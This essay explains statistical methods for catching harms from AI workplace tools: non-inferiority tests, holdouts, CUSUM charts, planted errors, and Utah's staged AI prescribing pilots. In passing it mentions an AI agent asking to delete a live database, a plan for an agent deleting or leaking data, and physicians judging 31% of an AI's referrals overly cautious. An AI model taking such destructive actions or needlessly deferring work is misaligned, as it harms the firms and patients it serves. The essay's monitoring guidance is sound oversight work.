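Suppose graders find defects in 20 of 500 documents written without the tool and in 30 of 500 written with it. The difference between 4% and 6% is not statistically significant, but a pilot report would be wrong to conclude from this that quality did not suffer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 percentage points better with the tool to 4.7 points worse, and at the worse end the tool has more than doubled the defect rate. A smaller trial would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so a firm that treats a non-significant result as reassurance is more likely to be reassured when its evidence is weaker.

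A non-inferiority test checks whether an outcome has worsened by less than a limit fixed in advance. It starts by assuming that the tool does at least that much harm, and the firm has to collect enough evidence to reject the assumption. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or easier to take and only has to work about as well as the old one. For documents, the steps are:

1. Fix the limit, Δ, before seeing any results.
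2. Calculate how many documents each group needs. If p is the usual defect rate, n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ Δ².
3. Grade a random sample from each group without knowing which documents involved AI.
4. Add 1.645 standard errors to the measured difference. The tool passes if the total is below Δ.

With a 4% defect rate and a limit of one percentage point, the calculation is:

6.18 × 0.0768 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 4,700 documents in each group

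The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which gives a tool exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. The 0.84 again corresponds to 80% power, which here is the chance that a harmless tool passes.

With 4,700 documents per group, the tool passes only if its measured defect rate is at most about a third of a point higher than the other group's. A tool that actually adds half a point, an increase the firm has said it can accept, passes only about one time in three, so a failed test does not prove the tool is harmful. Lowering the limit to half a point would require about 19,000 documents per group.

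Firms usually want to guard against several harms at once. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify does this. A team trying to increase the time people spend on music might also have to show that podcast listening has not fallen by more than a set limit. If a change must pass every such test, Spotify does not need to make each test stricter, because extra tests only give a harmful change more chances to fail.

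Additional tests also give a harmless change more chances to fail by chance. With five independent tests at 80% power, a harmless tool would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Restoring an 80% chance overall requires about 96% power on each test, which raises the number of documents needed from 4,700 to about 8,900.

Spotify also tests each of these measures for any deterioration. A very large trial could show that a tool raised defects from 4% to 4.5%, which is within a one-point limit but still clearly worse than no tool. Managers might accept that increase in return for faster work, but they should know about it.

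### Holdout groups

A non-inferiority test covers only the months when the firm has two groups to compare. The firm can extend the comparison with a holdout group, a randomly chosen group that stays without the tool, or on an older version, after the wider rollout. The firm records the same outcomes for the holdout group and everyone else, compares them on dates set in advance, and then gives the holdout group the tool.

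Online platforms have the most experience with holdouts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In one example, Facebook switched off some of its filters against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, so a one-month trial would have favoured removing the filters. After two years, however, they were less active than other users.

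The experts say such reversals are rare. A review of 200 experiments at Netflix found that the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. This is encouraging for short pilots, but two months is still too short for many of the harms discussed here. Platforms also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have little long-run evidence about those changes. The experts expected reversals mainly in a few areas, including content quality, which an AI writing tool could slowly damage.

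A lasting effect can also grow. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Holdouts are usually small, because each person in one may be missing a better tool. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn keeps around 5% of users on the old version, usually for more than a month. For a fixed number of people, a 5%/95% split gives a confidence interval about 2.3 times as wide as an even split. Xu and colleagues recommend a holdout only when the firm knows what it wants to learn, because LinkedIn learned nothing from most of its holdouts.

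### Charts that add up small changes

Factories inspect samples of their output continuously, and a slow decline may never produce one alarming sample. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the small excesses instead. The resulting chart is called a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each sample, the inspector calculates:

new total = old total + defects found − allowance

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. If it reaches a threshold, the inspector investigates.

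Suppose a firm grades 200 documents a week and normally finds eight with defects, or 4%. It wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 6%, or twelve a week. A suitable allowance is ten, midway between eight and twelve, and the threshold can also be ten.

| Week | Defective documents | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | +3 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 3 |
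| 5 | 14 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 12 | +2 | 9 |
| 7 | 13 | +3 | 12: investigate |

No single week looks alarming, since a normal process would produce 14 or more defective documents about once every seven months. But the chart combines evidence across weeks. With these settings, it takes five or six weeks on average to detect a rise to 6%, and gives a false alarm about once every six years. A rule that reacts only to a single week with 17 or more defects has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about ten weeks to detect the same rise.

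A CUSUM chart cannot show why defects rose. The cause may be a new model, tired checkers or an unusually hard month. A second chart for the holdout group helps, because a hard month should raise defects in both groups.

### Looking at the same work again

The chart includes only defects that graders can see when the work is new. To find defects that appear later, the firm can pick a random sample of finished work, some done with the tool and some without, and examine it again after 6 and 12 months. Graders record which items needed repairs, led to complaints or turned out to contain a security flaw, and how long the repairs took.

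If defects take nine months on average to surface, as in the earlier example, about 15% will have appeared when a three-month pilot ends. That share rises to 49% six months after an item is finished and 74% after twelve months.

The firm has to choose the sample when the work is finished and keep every item in it. If graders pick from whatever is still in use a year later, they will miss documents discarded for being wrong. Grading the same items in both audits also rules out a different mix of work as the cause of any change between them.

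### Testing the checkers

An audit of finished work may show that errors got through without showing whether the tool made more of them or staff caught fewer. A firm can directly measure how well staff catch errors by planting known errors in the work they check. Airports test security screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

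An office could have someone outside the team change a figure or add an invented reference in a few AI drafts before they reach a reviewer. That person would keep a list of these planted errors and remove any the reviewer misses before the document goes out. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If they also find 24 real errors in the same period, the drafts probably contained about 30, of which about six got through.

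This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. People also search better when errors are more common, so planting errors may make reviewers more careful. That benefits the firm, but the measured catch rate will then overstate how well teams without planted errors catch real ones.

#### Unaided skill

Reviewers also need enough skill to recognise a mistake, and the trial in which developers learned a new library suggests that AI can slow the development of that skill. To check for this, the firm asks a random sample of staff to do a realistic task without AI before the rollout, and tasks of similar difficulty 6 and 12 months later. The holdout group does the same tasks, so any effects of practice or of differences in difficulty between the tasks are the same for both groups.

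Such tests need only about 145 people in each group to detect a five-point difference if scores typically vary by 15 points. The tasks should cover skills that the firm would need if the tool failed, such as finding a fault in unfamiliar code, rather than skills that matter little, such as remembering commands.

#### Near misses

A near miss is an error that somebody caught before it did harm, such as when an engineer refuses an AI agent's request to delete a live database. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976.

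Reports are useful mainly for finding harms that nobody anticipated. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients for the same reason. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how willing people are to write them. A rise after a training session is probably a good sign, and a department that never reports anything may be more worrying than one that does.

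### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah is using several of these methods in a pilot with patients. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels without a visit to a doctor. The pilot lasts a year and widens in stages.

Accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving the first prescriptions, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. In the second, a physician reviews cases weekly after the AI has issued the prescriptions, and in the last, a physician audits at least 10% each month. The company's account, in ABC News' *Medical company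 announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), matches the state's and adds the patient numbers.

If no errors were recorded, the rule of three would give these upper limits on the error rate. The last line assumes that the first two stages take the minimum time, leaving nine months at 1,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Prescriptions that physicians review | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
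|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | All 100, in advance | 1 in 33 |
| Up to the 500th patient | All 500 so far, the later 400 afterwards | 1 in 167 |
| Monthly audits | 900 of 9,000 | 1 in 300 |

A clean first stage would therefore be weak evidence about the AI, but the stage is safe because two doctors check each prescription before the patient receives it. The third stage would give stronger evidence but is less safe. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a hidden error, the firm would issue about nine such prescriptions in nine months, and the audits would have roughly a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

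Besides the sample, the state requires physicians to review every reported side effect and disagreement. If a severe event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full review. These rules work for harms that patients notice, but they would not reveal a treatment that was merely the wrong choice. The first stage can also end after four weeks, while acne creams can take two or three months to work.

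To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case it has to refuse, such as a pregnant patient. An AI whose true agreement rate was 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, so the first condition is a reasonable filter even with few patients. The second is weaker than it sounds, because if only ten of the patients should have been refused, an AI that refused all ten could still miss a quarter of such cases in future.

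#### Agreement with doctors

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, suggests that agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and the share approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. That share could only rise, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

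According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a 91% agreement rate may fall short of 100% partly because competent doctors differ on some cases. But doctors can also agree with an AI because they make the same mistake. The state scores disagreements for risk and has commissioned an outside evaluation, a sensible step because the published figures come from Doctronic's own physicians.

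Utah has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The AI could originally move to looser supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, across about 190 drugs. Each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, the AI could have qualified for looser supervision on antidepressants by renewing blood-pressure pills, even if it had hardly ever renewed an antidepressant.

In April 2026, before that change, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still approving every refill. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the later stages, arguing in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review episodic rather than continuous. That description is fair, and the arithmetic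 above supports the concern. But reviewing everything indefinitely would remove most of the saving, and reviewers who almost never find an error may stop checking carefully.

The published stages also lack a comparison group of patients who get ordinary care. LinkedIn's rollouts include a comparison because they separate limiting damage from measuring effects. A change goes to a few users first, moves quickly to half of them once it seems safe, and stays there for at least a week so that analysts can compare the halves. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a change at a small stage for too long can do more damage than expanding it. A change that cuts revenue by 1% would go unnoticed for two weeks among 10% of users, and would lose more revenue in that time than in two days among 50%, when analysts could detect it. This reasoning suits common, reversible harms, but the number of people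 exposed matters more when a harm is rare and permanent.

### Problems with monitoring

Planted errors and skill tests produce scores for named people. If managers use the scores in appraisals, staff will have good reason to resent the tests and hide near misses. The firm can tell people about the tests in advance, report results only for groups, and keep individual scores from line managers. This makes it harder to help anyone who has stopped checking for errors, but the programme probably won't last without these protections.

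**False alarms.** A firm that tests ten unrelated measures every month at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each month. Managers soon learn to ignore the alarms. Ten CUSUM charts with the settings above would produce a false alarm about every seven or eight months, which is rare enough for the firm to investigate every alarm properly.

Teams can game the measures used to monitor them. Sigerson and colleagues mention a platform measure based on whether users were active after seven days. A team could improve it by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. A software team could meet a limit on bug fixes by recording repairs as new features. Auditors from outside the team can check a sample of the records, and it helps if nobody's bonus depends on what the records show. Utah's agreements are written so that a company gains nothing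 by sending fewer cases to a doctor.

A tool can look safer than it is if staff in the holdout group use AI anyway. Suppose the tool raises the defect rate by 1.5 points, but 40% of the holdout group use their own chatbots, with the same effect. The measured difference is then only 0.9 points, which is below a one-point limit. This mixing also makes a tool's benefits look smaller than they are. Careless grading can hide harm too, since graders who miss half of all defects halve the measured difference between the groups. The firm should ask holdout staff what they use, without punishing them for the answer.

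The AI model will probably change several times during a year-long holdout, so the holdout measures the effect of a changing series of tools. The platform experts list this among their unsolved problems. Even a small adjustment can require new evidence. After physicians judged 31% of its AI's referrals to a doctor overly cautious, Doctronic said it could tune the system to approve more, but the earlier results would not be enough to evaluate the tuned system. A firm can repeat the quick tests after each update, using planted errors and a fixed set of old tasks with known answers. Its findings about its permissions and its staff's skills stay valid longer.

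### A plan for a firm of 5,000

Suppose a firm has 500 teams of ten people, each person writes 40 documents a month, and 4% of the documents have a defect. The firm wants to introduce an AI tool that can also act as an agent in its document system. Its plan combines the methods above with a lottery among teams.

| When | What the firm does | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Lists harms, tests skills, and checks what the agent's accounts can delete | Dangerous permissions |
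| Month 1 | Gives 100 people the tool and has colleagues check all 4,000 documents | Serious errors more common than about 1 in 1,300 |
| Months 2 to 4 | Gives the tool to 250 teams drawn by lot, and grades 10,000 documents from each half | A rise of one point in the defect rate |
| Months 5 to 16 | Gives the tool to everyone except a holdout of 50 teams, and charts 200 graded documents a week | A rise from 4% to 6%, in about six weeks |
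| 6 and 12 months after the lottery stage | Re-examines 1,250 documents from each half | A doubling of late defects from 2% to 4% |
| Every quarter | Plants 100 errors | The catch rate, to within about eight points |
| Months 10 and 16 | Tests 150 holdout staff and 150 users without AI | A five-point loss of skill |

In the lottery stage, the firm has to grade more than 4,700 documents per group because teammates' documents resemble each other. If it grades 40 documents from each team and the correlation between teammates' documents is 0.02, it needs about 8,400 per group. The holdout is less precise because it has only 50 teams. If the firm grades 5,000 of their documents over the year, it can rule out a rise of about 1.3 points. It can also detect a difference of about 4% in output.

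The firm sets its stopping rules in advance. If the tool fails the test in month 4, the firm pauses the rollout while it grades more documents or fixes the problem. If the agent deletes or leaks data at any point, the firm revokes its access that day, and staff go back to approving each of its actions.

Grading about 40,000 documents, at ten minutes each and £30 an hour, costs about £200,000. A year of licences at £25 a month each costs £1.35 million. A firm of 200 people could not afford equivalent grading, and would learn more from checking permissions, planting errors and collecting near misses.

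Even this plan finds some harms only after they have become common. If the defect rate rose to 6%, staff would produce about 5,000 extra defective documents in the six weeks before the chart showed the rise.

Monitoring is much weaker against rare disasters. By the end of month 4, users will have written about 300,000 documents. A harm that occurs once in a million documents would have only a 26% chance of appearing before the firm extends the tool to nearly everyone. By month 16 the chance is about 91%, but for a harm ten times rarer it is still only 22%. The holdout wouldn't help the firm decide whether the tool caused the harm, because 500 people write too few documents to show how often such accidents happen without the tool. Restricting what the agent can delete protects the firm better than monitoring does.

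The plan would also miss errors that graders, customers and staff all fail to recognise, and any harm that affects the holdout group as much as everyone else. If junior staff take five years to become experts, a one-year holdout cannot show whether people who learned the job with AI will ever reach that level.
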